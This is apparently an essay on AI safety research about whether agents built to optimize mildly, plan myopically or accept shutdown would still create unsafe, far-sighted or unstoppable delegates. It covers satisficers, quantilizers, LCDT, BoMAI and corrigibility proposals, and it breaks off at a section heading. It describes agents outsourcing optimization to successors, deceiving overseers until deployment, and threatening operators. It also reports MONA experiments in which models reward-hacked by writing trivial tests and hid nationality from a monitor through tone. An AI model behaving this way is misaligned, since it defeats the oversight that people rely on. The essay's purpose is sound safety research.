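Arbital describes the weakness of satisficers as a lack of *reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of choosing, and reflectively stable if it also wouldn't be content to switch to another. A satisficer is consistent because it would be content to build another satisficer, but it isn't stable because it may be just as content to build a maximizer.

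Capping the utility doesn't solve this, because the AI still maximizes expected utility. In Arbital's example, an AI gets a utility of 1 if it paints at least one car pink and 0 if it doesn't. Painting more cars doesn't directly add utility, but the AI can never be certain that it has painted one. It prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99.9% chance, so it might use enormous resources to get a little closer to 100%.

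A real satisficer would accept any plan with at least, say, a 95% chance of success, so it could paint one car and stop. But it would also accept a plan with a 99.999999% chance, such as handing the job to a maximizer.

Arbital adds that a mild agent can bring in stronger optimization without building anything that looks like an agent. Even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular temperature. At many steps in its reasoning, the agent can also take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one. A ban on building maximizers would not cover these cases. Arbital compares the problem to a lazy person who is clever enough to build a powerful AI and does so because it is less work than doing the job.

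A target with an upper limit gives an agent a reason not to become some kinds of maximizer. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal would not turn itself into something that makes as many paperclips as possible, because the expected number would then be more than 11. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

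Suppose the acceptable range in the building example is 15 to 17 units. The unrestricted delegate now fails if *c* is below 1, because it produces too much. But the parent could tell the delegate to make as sure as possible of producing 16 units. The delegate would then be in the same position as the AI with the pink car.

### Seeking power without maximizing

Researchers have often argued that a maximizer will seek power because resources and options are useful for almost any goal. Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that many agents that don't maximize, including satisficers, have a similar tendency.

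In a simple version of their example, Pac-Man can go one way to reach a single outcome or the other way to reach either of two. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, and there are six ways to assign these values. A maximizer goes towards the pair in four of the six cases. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always goes towards the pair in the two cases where both of these are in it, and half the time in the other four. Averaged over all six cases, both agents go towards the pair two-thirds of the time.

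Turner and Tadepalli's general result compares a group of outcomes with a larger group that contains *n* copies of it. At least *n* times as many assignments of value make the agent favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one. They prove this for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, even one that always picks the worst option.

If launching a powerful delegate makes many more outcomes possible than working alone, most goals would probably tilt a satisficer towards launching one. For instance, suppose working alone leads to one outcome and launching a delegate can lead to any of nine others. Averaged over every way of assigning the same set of values to these ten outcomes, the satisficer would launch the delegate 90% of the time.

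However, the result is based on counting possible goals, and designers don't choose an agent's goal at random. A satisficer that can easily reach its target alone doesn't need to launch anything. For quantilizers, the proof also assumes a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability. Taylor's design relies on a base distribution that makes extreme actions rare, so we can conclude little from the result about a quantilizer for which launches are unusual.

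### Goals stated as ranges

SatisfIA, led by Jobst Heitzig, takes a different approach to agents that don't maximize. People give the agent an *aspiration*, a range that some result should fall into. For example, an AI managing the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Unlike a satisficer, the agent has no score to increase, so it doesn't treat more as better once the result reaches the bottom of the range.

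The agent uses a model of the world to work out which results each action would leave possible. It picks one or more candidate actions that could meet the aspiration and look fairly safe, then chooses among them at random, with probabilities set so that the expected result meets the aspiration. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the aspiration for the next step.

In the building example with *c* at 1, suppose the aspiration is an expected yield of exactly 15 units. The agent can meet it by copying itself with probability 5/6 or by building the unrestricted delegate with probability 5/7, working alone otherwise in both cases. Like the satisficer's threshold, the aspiration doesn't determine which option the agent picks, but this agent has a further step in which it can use safety criteria to choose.

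The team gives the same answer to Turner and Tadepalli. It doesn't recommend satisficers or quantilizers, and thinks that explicit safety criteria should select the plan instead of chance. The team suspects that the power-seeking result depends on the agent choosing uniformly at random from a set of policies. The theorem is broader and covers every rule based only on expected utilities. But the reply still works, because an agent that also considers how much a plan would change the world isn't using expected utilities alone.

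The criteria SatisfIA lists are meant to be useful for any task, and include how much the agent changes its environment, how novel its behaviour is, and how drastically it could alter the world. Turning such ideas into formulas is difficult. In one of the team's test cases, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. One simple criterion for avoiding extreme actions led it to harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. Another led it to do nothing for four days and harvest the maximum on the last two.

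### What the safety criteria ask of delegates

None of these criteria directly requires an agent's delegates to be safe. SatisfIA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might "outsource" maximization to others. Preventing this would require an extra rule against causing other agents to maximize, which the project leaves out of scope for now.

The criteria could still discourage some launches indirectly. A limit on change counts against building a delegate that the agent predicts will change the world a great deal. A limit on novelty also helps if launches are unusual but, as with the quantilizer, it would count against an unusual but safe delegate too.

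A limit on the agent's own power is less reliable. It would discourage the agent from building a delegate it could steer, because that would add to the agent's power. But a delegate that ignored the agent's instructions might add nothing to the agent's power, however powerful the delegate was. The agent could even satisfy the limit by giving resources to such a delegate. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the power of the agent and everything it has set running, much as Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown includes subagents.

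The team also advises against always choosing the action that looks safest, because any measure of safety may leave something out. It suggests making safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness. If the agent is 100 times as likely to choose the mixture with the copy as the one with the unrestricted delegate, it chooses the latter about 1% of the time and has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 such decisions. Alternatively, the team suggests applying one criterion as a filter before the others, so the agent never considers actions that fail it. With a filter on delegates, the risk would not accumulate over many decisions, provided the filter recognized the delegates.

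Arbital suggests that building an agent that optimizes hard should not pass such a filter as mild, however little effort it takes, but that building one as mild as its parent could. To apply this filter, the parent would have to tell the two kinds of agent apart. SatisfIA defines a maximizer by the algorithm inside it, because any behaviour can be described after the fact as maximizing something. On that definition, the parent would need to know how its delegate works. That may be easy if the delegate is a planning program the parent wrote, but it is much harder if the delegate is another developer's language model.

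## Would a short-horizon agent create a long-horizon successor?

Unlike mild optimization, which limits how hard an agent pursues its goal, a myopic objective limits how far ahead the agent looks. Many of the plans that worry designers most, such as winning people's trust to abuse it later, benefit the agent only after some time. An agent that gives no weight to outcomes that late has no reason to begin such a plan, but it may still be able to create another agent that looks further ahead.

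### Four meanings of myopia

Researchers use the word for several different limits, which leave out different things.

| Kind of myopia | What the agent counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step reward | Reward for the action it is taking now | All later rewards |
| Episode reward | Rewards until the current episode ends | Later episodes |
| End date | Results up to a set time | Everything after that time |
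| Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) | Results at any time, unless they depend on influencing an agent | Its influence on other agents and on its own later decisions |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines myopic reinforcement learning as maximizing only the reward for the present timestep. This limits the agent's ingenuity because the user has to work out which actions will lead to good results later. An agent that maximizes reward over an episode, which is one run of a task, can plan within that episode, giving up reward at one step to get more at another.

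An agent's end date can be fixed, or it can move along with the agent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent with a moving end date, which runs indefinitely but at each moment plans only *N* steps ahead. Designers also have to decide how to measure time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) mentions that an AI might find ways to stop and start its internal clock. An agent whose deadline depended on that clock could stop it while a slow delegate worked, so that the results still arrived before the deadline.

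It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes video recommenders that choose one video at a time but optimize a long-term metric, such as how long a person keeps watching. Such a system implicitly learns which sequences of videos do best on that metric, so its effective horizon may be the longest one in its metrics. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking.

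### No reason to build for later, and no reason not to

We might expect a myopic agent to avoid building long-horizon successors. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, an agent that plans *N* steps ahead never invests in new capabilities that take more than *N* steps to pay off. A successor whose advantages all come later than that is such an investment, so the agent won't give anything up to build it.

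But a long-horizon successor may also be useful before the parent's deadline, and nothing in the argument implies that the parent would reject it. The parent compares delegates only by what they yield before that deadline, whatever their horizons. Suppose the parent looks ten steps ahead, and a short-horizon delegate would yield 16 units by then. The table compares that yield with those of three long-horizon delegates, again using invented numbers that already allow for the resources used to build them.

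| Long-horizon delegate | Yield by the parent's horizon | What the parent does |
|---|---|---|
| Invests for later | 12 | Avoids it |
| Works at the same pace as the short-horizon delegate | 16 | Is indifferent |
| Works harder now so as to be kept running | 17 | Prefers it |

The investing delegate might spend four steps making tools and then produce 2 units per step, while the short-horizon delegate produces 1.6 units per step from the start. The investor catches up at step 20, when both have produced 32 units. A parent that looked 30 steps ahead would therefore choose the investor, by 52 units to 48. The original parent would also choose the investor if the tools took only one step to make, because the investor would then produce 18 units by step ten, compared with 16 for the short-horizon delegate. The protection depends on investments taking longer to pay off than the parent looks ahead,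 and better tools could make them pay off sooner.

When the two delegates yield the same amount, any small difference decides which one the parent chooses, so it leaves out the short horizon if adding it takes effort. If only long-horizon models are available, the parent uses one of them.

The hard-working delegate is the most worrying of the three. It has plans for after step ten, and it expects people to keep a good worker running. Suppose that once it has secured its position, it does 50 units of harm. A parent with the same goal and a longer horizon would compare 17 − 50 with 16 and refuse to build it, but the short-horizon parent doesn't count the harm. Myopia also weakens Salib's reason for expecting AIs to be wary of improving themselves. A successor with the wrong goal may do most of its damage after the parent's deadline, and a myopic parent doesn't care about damage that late.

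A long-horizon delegate might not work harder. If it didn't expect to be replaced, it might save its effort for later, like the investor. Its incentive to work hard is strongest where people regularly replace weak performers, as a careful developer probably would.

### Acting for the future without caring about it

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways even the parent's refusal to invest could fail. Its test case is a button that gives the agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that doesn't press it is giving up reward now to have more later, which is also what a deceptive agent does when it behaves well in training so that it can act differently after release.

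One reason not to press the button is *superrationality*, which is reasoning that similar agents will make similar choices. An agent that expects its predecessor to have thought as it does can infer that if it doesn't press the button, its predecessor didn't either. It gives up 1 unit but avoids losing 10, so it is 9 units better off even if it doesn't care about the next episode.

The same reasoning could make the investing delegate attractive. Suppose building it lowers the present yield from 16 to 12 but leaves the next episode's agent 10 units better off. If the parent thinks its own choice shows what its predecessor chose, it expects 12 + 10 = 22 units from building the investor and 16 from not building it. It therefore builds the investor, even though it gives no weight to the future.

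Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. In a variant of the test, pressing the button imposes a penalty of 10 units on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on won't press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000.

The post suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" that ignores considerations like these. One requirement, an inheritance criterion, is that the agent never turn itself into or create an agent that uses a different decision theory. The post says that *causal decision theory*, under which an agent considers only what its action would cause, doesn't meet this requirement. Such an agent can't bind itself to keep a promise, so it does badly when others can predict it. This gives it a reason to become an agent that can make binding promises.

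A myopic parent has the same problem with promises, and a long-horizon delegate could solve it. Suppose a supplier could provide computing time that would add 5 units now, in return for payment after the parent's deadline. A short-horizon delegate would have no reason to pay, so a supplier that understood this would refuse the deal. A long-horizon delegate that wanted to deal with the supplier again would pay, so the supplier could agree. If the two delegates are otherwise equally good, the long-horizon one yields 21 units and the short-horizon one yields 16. The parent therefore prefers the delegate that cares about the future, and it ignores the payment because that comes after its deadline.

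Commenters on the post were pessimistic about meeting the requirement. One thought it would be about as hard as aligning the agent. Another thought that current training methods already push reward-seeking agents towards some of the other properties on the list, but that this one was hard to guarantee because long-term values seem likely to prevail when an agent reasons for long enough.

### Far-sighted thinking inside a myopic agent

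*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that people have long-term aims, so there will plausibly be demand for AI systems that can handle long-term tasks such as running a factory. A myopic agent might meet this demand by imitating someone far-sighted. At each step, it would predict only what that person would do next, and the long-term planning would come from the person being imitated.

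Hubinger has defended a version of this idea. The agent would imitate a process that people trust, such as HCH, an idealized person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Running HCH directly would be far too slow, so the agent would predict its answers. Hubinger claims that a suitably myopic imitator would never have a motive of its own to deceive people.

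His critics replied that this only moves the danger. They compared the proposal to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which just makes the impossible part harder to find. One of them likened Yudkowsky's view to a conservation law, in which a plan can reliably bring about a particular distant result only if something has reasoned about distant results. For example, someone who always gets to the shop, whichever of two roads is closed, must in some way respond to the closure. A plan that changes the world has many more such obstacles. An agent that imitates far-sighted reasoning well also copies any deception in it, and an imitation too poor to include the deception will probably lack the useful planning too.

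Hubinger agreed that an agent imitating a deceiver would deceive, and said that designers should therefore have the agent imitate something that wouldn't. He also accepted that a competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning fully, but thought it could do so without having long-term goals. He didn't expect ordinary training to produce such an agent by default, and thought the hardest part was finding a training process that would. Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently faithful copy of a trusted person would come many years too late, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be lethal. Hubinger thought this was a fair objection to plain imitation but not to his proposal.

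The dispute was about deception, but both positions have consequences for delegates. An imitator builds whatever the imitated person would build. If that person would start a program to run the factory for twenty years, so would the imitator, despite its own short horizon. The program would also be relatively easy for it to write, because an agent that can predict far-sighted planning in detail already knows most of what it takes to write one.

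A myopic agent might also run a far-sighted program just to answer a question. If someone asks it for the best site for a port, the most accurate method may be to run a planner that looks fifty years ahead. The agent wants only a good answer now, but the planner might have its own goals and choose an answer that serves them. This worry comes up in the discussion of *Myopia Mythology*, an openly speculative post that arranges minds on a spectrum from extremely myopic to extremely far-sighted, with the good ones at both ends and the dangerous ones in between. On that view, an agent looking for help should run only computations from the two extremes.

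A commenter added that a myopic system can also be made of far-sighted parts. Scientists may plan long-term for money and status, but the incentives of science are supposed to direct their work toward accurate results. If so, some long-horizon delegates could be safe within a well-designed system, though the parent agent would have to prefer such a system and be able to build it.

### An agent that thinks it can't influence others

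*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes limiting which effects an agent considers, rather than how far ahead it looks. The agent represents the world as a diagram of causes and effects in which some points are decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then acts as if those decisions didn't depend on what it does, and predicts them from a fixed set of expectations.

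The post tests this on a model of deception in which an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. It can cooperate or defect. Defecting in training earns 1 unit and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4, so a patient agent has a reason to cooperate until it is deployed. The LCDT agent believes it can't affect what the overseer does, so it sees no benefit in seeming cooperative. It defects every time, and people discover the problem during training.

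The agent treats self-modification the same way. It believes it can't influence the decisions of its modified self, so it sees no point in the change and is expected to do nothing, which takes the least effort. This result is sensitive to where the links are cut. A variant that cuts them one decision later modifies itself in all but one of the tests that allow self-modification.

In the building example, an LCDT parent assumes that a delegate's decisions don't depend on anything the parent does, so building one seems like wasted effort. It works alone and gets 10 units, although a copy would have raised the yield to 16. The post acknowledges that, by the same reasoning, an LCDT agent would never ask a person to open a door.

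The result holds only if the parent recognizes the delegate as an agent. LCDT depends on a diagram that marks which things are agents, so Armstrong's difficulty in defining a subagent applies here too. If the parent doesn't classify a planning program as an agent, it takes into account everything the program will achieve and has the usual reasons to build it. LCDT sets no time limit, so this includes achievements in the distant future. In the post's example, an LCDT agent could start a paperclip factory as the first step of a long plan if it expected its later self to continue the plan regardless.

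Critics also argue that an LCDT agent will reason very badly about any agents it creates. If it builds a simulation containing agents, it must assume that nothing it changes elsewhere in the simulation affects what those agents do, or even whether they exist. One critic thought this was incoherent because, although an agent can pretend that others ignore its influence when they choose among their options, it can't consistently pretend that they have options they don't have. An LCDT agent could delete the files a delegate needs and still expect the delegate to finish the job.

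This could make the parent careless as well as ineffective. Suppose a script saves the parent 1 unit of effort but also launches a long-horizon agent. The parent believes running the script doesn't affect what that agent does, so it runs the script.

One defence treats LCDT as a description of what the agent aims at rather than a belief about the world. This helps with the complaint that a clever agent would stop believing something obviously false, but it doesn't help the parent predict its delegates.

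### Why the boxed agent needs a room

A time limit works badly if the agent can make large changes to the world before time runs out. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore combine reward limited to a single episode with a physical barrier. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

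Without the room, an agent with a day-long episode could launch a delegate on the internet in the morning and have it take control of the rewards by the afternoon. A far-sighted delegate might be the best choice, since it would also want to stay in control. The room prevents anything BoMAI does from reaching the outside world until its rewards for the episode are final, so taking over the world would not increase those rewards, even if BoMAI knew exactly how to do it.

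The room doesn't remove every risk, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. Both beliefs fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI held the first belief, it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later alter the memory.

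Cohen and colleagues deal with this through BoMAI's initial beliefs. They assume that a model of the world needs more memory if it has to track events outside the room during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ cells of memory in an episode starts with a weight proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is one half, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. They prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to models that give it a reason to interfere outside. Their evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the task's environment. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, to an algorithm that nobody could run in practice.

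Even with the guarantee, BoMAI is only indifferent to what happens in the outside world. Cohen and colleagues note that it could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and that once it had the reward it would have no incentive to disable the threat. They think such a threat would hardly be credible, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

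That reply is weaker if people want to use BoMAI's answer. Suppose the operator asks for a program to manage a power grid. BoMAI has an incentive to offer the program that most convinces him, which might be one that plans years ahead. If he would reward a short-horizon program slightly less, the comparison is again 17 against 16. The room keeps BoMAI from launching the program, but the operator then takes it outside and runs it. Cohen and colleagues think misleading answers can safely be fixed by trial and error. That seems right for a faulty argument, but less so for a program that can act once it is outside.

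### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Agents that work on the internet don't work in a sealed room. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that could be used on such agents. It is meant to prevent *reward hacking* that takes more than one step. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want.

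Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be later without seeing its results. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking.

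They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned up to 1 unit for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and up to 1 unit for code that passed. Over ten runs with each method, the ordinary models learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Their measured reward was high, but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

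In another, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In all five runs, the ordinary models learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. The model described a Welsh teacher who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113 a year as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an otherwise identical English teacher as having very little disposable income. Penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary models scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on the applications. The MONA models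 scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their performance.

The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with very noisy predictions, it did well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

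These are small demonstrations. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers chose settings in which the hack was available. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it gives up both good and bad strategies that people can't understand. They thought it might become necessary, though not sufficient, once models could copy themselves and people could no longer detect or correct every hack.

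### Would the approver notice a successor?

None of these experiments had an agent build another, but one put the agent in much the same position as a parent that writes instructions for a delegate. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with a trial. A separate, frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result became the approval. The hack returned when the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality without any mention of it.

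They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This is hard to apply to delegates, because people usually judge a new model by trying it. A ten-step trial would favour the hard-working delegate, which yields 17 units and does its harm afterwards. But without a trial, the overseer has to judge the delegate from its design or from the parent's description.

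The overseer's foresight does help if it extends to the delegate. Suppose the overseer suspects that the hard-working delegate will later do 50 units of harm. That delegate's advantage over the short-horizon one is only 1 unit, so the parent will choose the short-horizon delegate if the overseer puts the probability of harm above 2%. If the overseer has no such suspicion, approval doesn't make the parent any more cautious.

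An overseer's foresight can also encourage long-horizon successors. The parent that looked ten steps ahead rejected the investing delegate because it yielded 12 units and its rival yielded 16. An overseer who looks 30 steps ahead expects 52 units from the investor and 48 from the rival, so it gives more approval for building the investor. This gives the parent a reason to build it, because the parent gets credit immediately for the later results. People may want that outcome, but they can no longer rely on the parent's short horizon to rule out such delegates.

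The difficulty remains even with better judges. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in the summaries and predict a high reward without revealing the trick. Similarly, traders who recognized that a delegate was working hard to keep its position could predict excellent results without mentioning the reason.

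MONA should work best when a parent would have to build a successor in stages that are useful only in combination. For example, renting computing power under a false description might bring no reward until the successor was running. Ordinary training could reward the whole sequence, but MONA does not reward an earlier stage for what a later one achieves. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately lacks this protection.

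But starting a successor may take a single command, and MONA does not prevent hacks that take one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step much too small to do unacceptable harm. Designers can easily underestimate the size of a step when an agent delegates. If a parent waits for its subagent to finish, as in Mistral Vibe, one of the parent's steps can contain everything the subagent does. The subagent might take a thousand actions while the overseer sees only the request and the final report. The training is then myopic about the parent's steps, but the subagent can still plan across all thousand actions.

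## Which designs make an agent want its delegates to be shutdownable?

Deference is the only one of the four designs that gives a parent its own reason to care whether people can stop its delegates, and that reason weakens as the parent becomes confident. A neutral parent cares only about its own shutdown, though it may copy itself because copies are easy to make. It has at most a weak reason to avoid handing over to a successor that resists shutdown. A quantilizer tends to avoid delegates that are rare in its base distribution, whether or not they are safe, and a satisficer accepts any delegate that meets its target. A myopic parent compares delegates only by what they achieve before its deadline.

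Utility indifference is a useful baseline because it gives no weight to whether delegates inherit shutdownability. Its correction term cancels any penalty in the shutdown score, so the agent chooses its delegates as a plain maximizer would. This is why it built construction machinery that nobody could stop. A design improves on this only if the parent would give something up to keep its delegates stoppable.

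Several proposals aim to make an agent want its delegates to be shutdownable. Rubi Hudson argues in *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) that designers should deal with unsafe delegates through the agent's ordinary goal, and in *Corrigibility Transformation* extends a different design to cover them. In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents that want people to shut them down. Nayebi has every new agent inherit the values of the agent that built it.

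| Design | Attitude to inheritance | Reason to pass the property on | What removes the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Indifferent | None | – |
| Neutrality about shutdown | Indifferent | None of its own, but copies are cheap and retraining is risky | Cheap access to other models, or a reliable way to train them |
| Quantilizer | Indifferent | None of its own, but it seldom picks rare actions | A base distribution in which launches are common |
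| Satisficer | Indifferent | None | – |
| Myopic objective | Indifferent | None of its own, but far-sighted delegates may be slow to pay off | Far-sighted delegates that do better before the deadline |
| Seeking its own shutdown | Indifferent | None | – |
| Deference | Instrumental reason | People can stop a delegate that has misunderstood them | Confidence, or oversight that is costly or unreliable |
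| Goal that favours reversible outcomes | Preference | People can't undo the launch of an unstoppable delegate | A job big enough to outweigh the preference |
| Recursive corrigibility | Preference | A penalty larger than any gain from an unsafe delegate | A delegate that the penalty's definition misses |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Preference | People can't correct mistakes made by a delegate they can't stop | Errors in what the agent has learned |
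| Carey and Everitt's three conditions | Built-in rule | Obedience covers everything the agent has set running | A delegate the agent doesn't recognize |
| Nayebi's ranked values | Built-in rule | The action that starts a new agent copies the values | An agent started in some other way |

### Putting inheritance into the ordinary goal

Hudson would reduce corrigibility to one of the five criteria of Soares and colleagues, that the agent does not try to prevent its own shutdown. Hudson calls this the only "anti-natural" criterion, meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't easily capture it. By contrast, designers can in principle write the wish to avoid building unsafe agents into the goal, by ranking a world with an unstoppable agent below a world without one.

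Hudson agrees that it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to create an incorrigible one. But it would be about as bad for the AI to steer an asteroid into the Earth or start a nuclear war, and nobody would call those failures of corrigibility. Hudson classes all three as failures of *safe exploration*, which here means avoiding drastic and permanent harm, and suggests making the whole goal favour low-impact, reversible outcomes instead of listing forbidden actions one by one.

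The construction machinery example shows why it matters where designers put such a preference. If the penalty of 50 for machinery that won't halt is part of the normal score, utility indifference doesn't cancel it. The stoppable version is then worth 9.9 and the unstoppable one −40, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent includes the stopping mechanism. More generally, Hudson says that utility indifference benefits from moving safe exploration into the normal goal.

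The comparison with asteroids seems less convincing. Hardly any job goes better if an asteroid hits the Earth, but many jobs go better with a delegate, and some go better still if nobody can interrupt the delegate. The agent will therefore often have a reason to build an unstoppable one. A preference for reversible outcomes counts against this, since people can't call such a delegate back, but a large enough job can outweigh any preference of fixed size. Hudson also says that no method for instilling such a preference was ready, and in 2024 knew of almost no safety researchers working on one.

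A commenter asked how anyone could tell, from the state of the universe in a hundred years, whether an AI had manipulated someone in 2032. Hudson answered that designers don't yet have the right tools to make an AI's actions low-impact and reversible. With such tools, they could prevent manipulation in the short term and use that time to turn a corrigible AI into a fully aligned one. Hudson later said that a ranking can include the history behind each outcome, but that nobody knows how to specify every form of manipulation a superintelligent AI might think of. An AI has to avoid every kind of manipulation, whereas a robot learning backflips needs to learn only some kinds of backflip. Unsafe delegates pose the same difficulty, because a parent that has learned to avoid the kinds it met in training may still build a kind it didn't meet.

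### Scoring a delegate as if nobody will correct it

*Corrigibility Transformation* argues that a corrigible agent has little value if it soon replaces itself with a more capable incorrigible one, so it also considers delegates. Its design for a single agent lets the agent reject corrections without sacrificing anything, then gives it a reason not to.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a job is worth 10 units to an agent, that people will try to stop it, and that disabling the off switch uses up 1 unit. An agent that has to obey any order it receives will disable the switch, because that leaves it with 9 units instead of none. If it could reject the order without losing anything, it would do that and keep all 10. Hudson's agent can reject orders this way, but its reward is the value it predicts it would get if it rejected corrections, whether or not it does reject them, plus a small bonus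 for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, doing the job and accepting corrections gives a reward of 10.1, compared with 9.1 if it also disables the switch. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses, and gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore starts the job, leaves the switch alone and stops when people tell it to.

Hudson gives two reasons why such an agent might still build an incorrigible delegate. A corrigible one may take more resources to make, for example because it needs extra training. It may also achieve less of the parent's goal, because people may change what it is working towards.

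The simplest design penalizes every action that creates an incorrigible agent by more than the parent could ever gain. To keep the penalty from reducing performance too much where delegates are especially useful, Hudson also extends the free rejection. Each agent can reject corrections to its delegates, to their delegates and so on, and a correction takes effect only if the agent being corrected and all its predecessors accept it. The parent then scores a corrigible delegate as if nobody would correct it.

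In the building example, suppose a copy would yield 17 units if nobody corrected it and yields 16 only because people probably will. When *c* is zero, the unrestricted delegate yields 18, so an ordinary parent sees it as 2 units better than the copy. Hudson's parent scores the copy at 17, so the advantage is only 1 and any penalty above 1 makes that parent choose the copy.

The smaller advantage also gives the parent less reason to look for loopholes. Hudson points out that the parent will sacrifice up to the value of what it is missing to get round the penalty "on a technicality". Here it would sacrifice up to 1 unit to find a delegate that does the work of the forbidden one but falls outside the definition, compared with 2 units without the extended rejection. This partly answers the objection of Soares and colleagues that penalties leave the original incentive in place.

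Hudson proves that the extended design passes corrigibility on through every generation, in a model where the designers already know which actions create incorrigible agents. In practice, the designers would have to work out when an agent has created another and which of its actions did so. They would also have to build a way for each agent to reject corrections to its descendants. This is dangerous because a parent whose training went wrong could veto corrections to all of them. Hudson's two gridworld experiments test agents working alone, so there is no experimental evidence yet that the design carries over to delegates.

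### Corrigibility as the only goal

Hudson wants the narrowest definition of corrigibility that is still useful, while Harms wants a broad one. Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that sees itself as a flawed tool and focuses on enabling its *principal* (the person it works for) to fix its mistakes. Obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down are supposed to follow from this aim. He calls his plan CAST, for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", because the agent has no other goal.

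Soares and colleagues found a tension between passing on shutdown behaviour and pursuing the normal goal. An agent with only Harms's goal would not face that tension in the same form. It does a job because its principal asked for it, so it gains nothing for itself from the 2 extra units that an unrestricted delegate might yield. An unstoppable delegate could make mistakes that the principal can't fix, which the agent tries to avoid. That gives the agent a more direct reason to pass on shutdown behaviour than any of the other designs provide, and the reason doesn't weaken when the agent becomes confident or the job gets larger.

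The reason depends on whom the delegate regards as its principal. If the delegate takes orders only from its parent, people can correct it only through the parent, and they lose control of it when they shut the parent down. A parent that had properly learned Harms's goal would presumably make the human the delegate's principal, but one that had learned only to produce obedient tools might not.

The goal also conflicts with itself if the principal asks for something that can't be stopped, such as a defence system that ignores all later orders. The agent has reason to build it, because it was told to, and reason to refuse, because the principal should stay able to fix mistakes. It should at least explain the danger before acting, but the goal as described doesn't settle what it should do if the principal insists.

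Harms hopes that a nearly corrigible agent will help people correct its remaining flaws. This could work for a single agent that people watch closely, but it is harder to rely on when the agent trains others, since an error could spread to many delegates before anyone notices. Harms lists training copies and successors among the things that could break the approach. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing down AI research would be much wiser, if that were possible.

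### What would a shutdown-seeking agent want?

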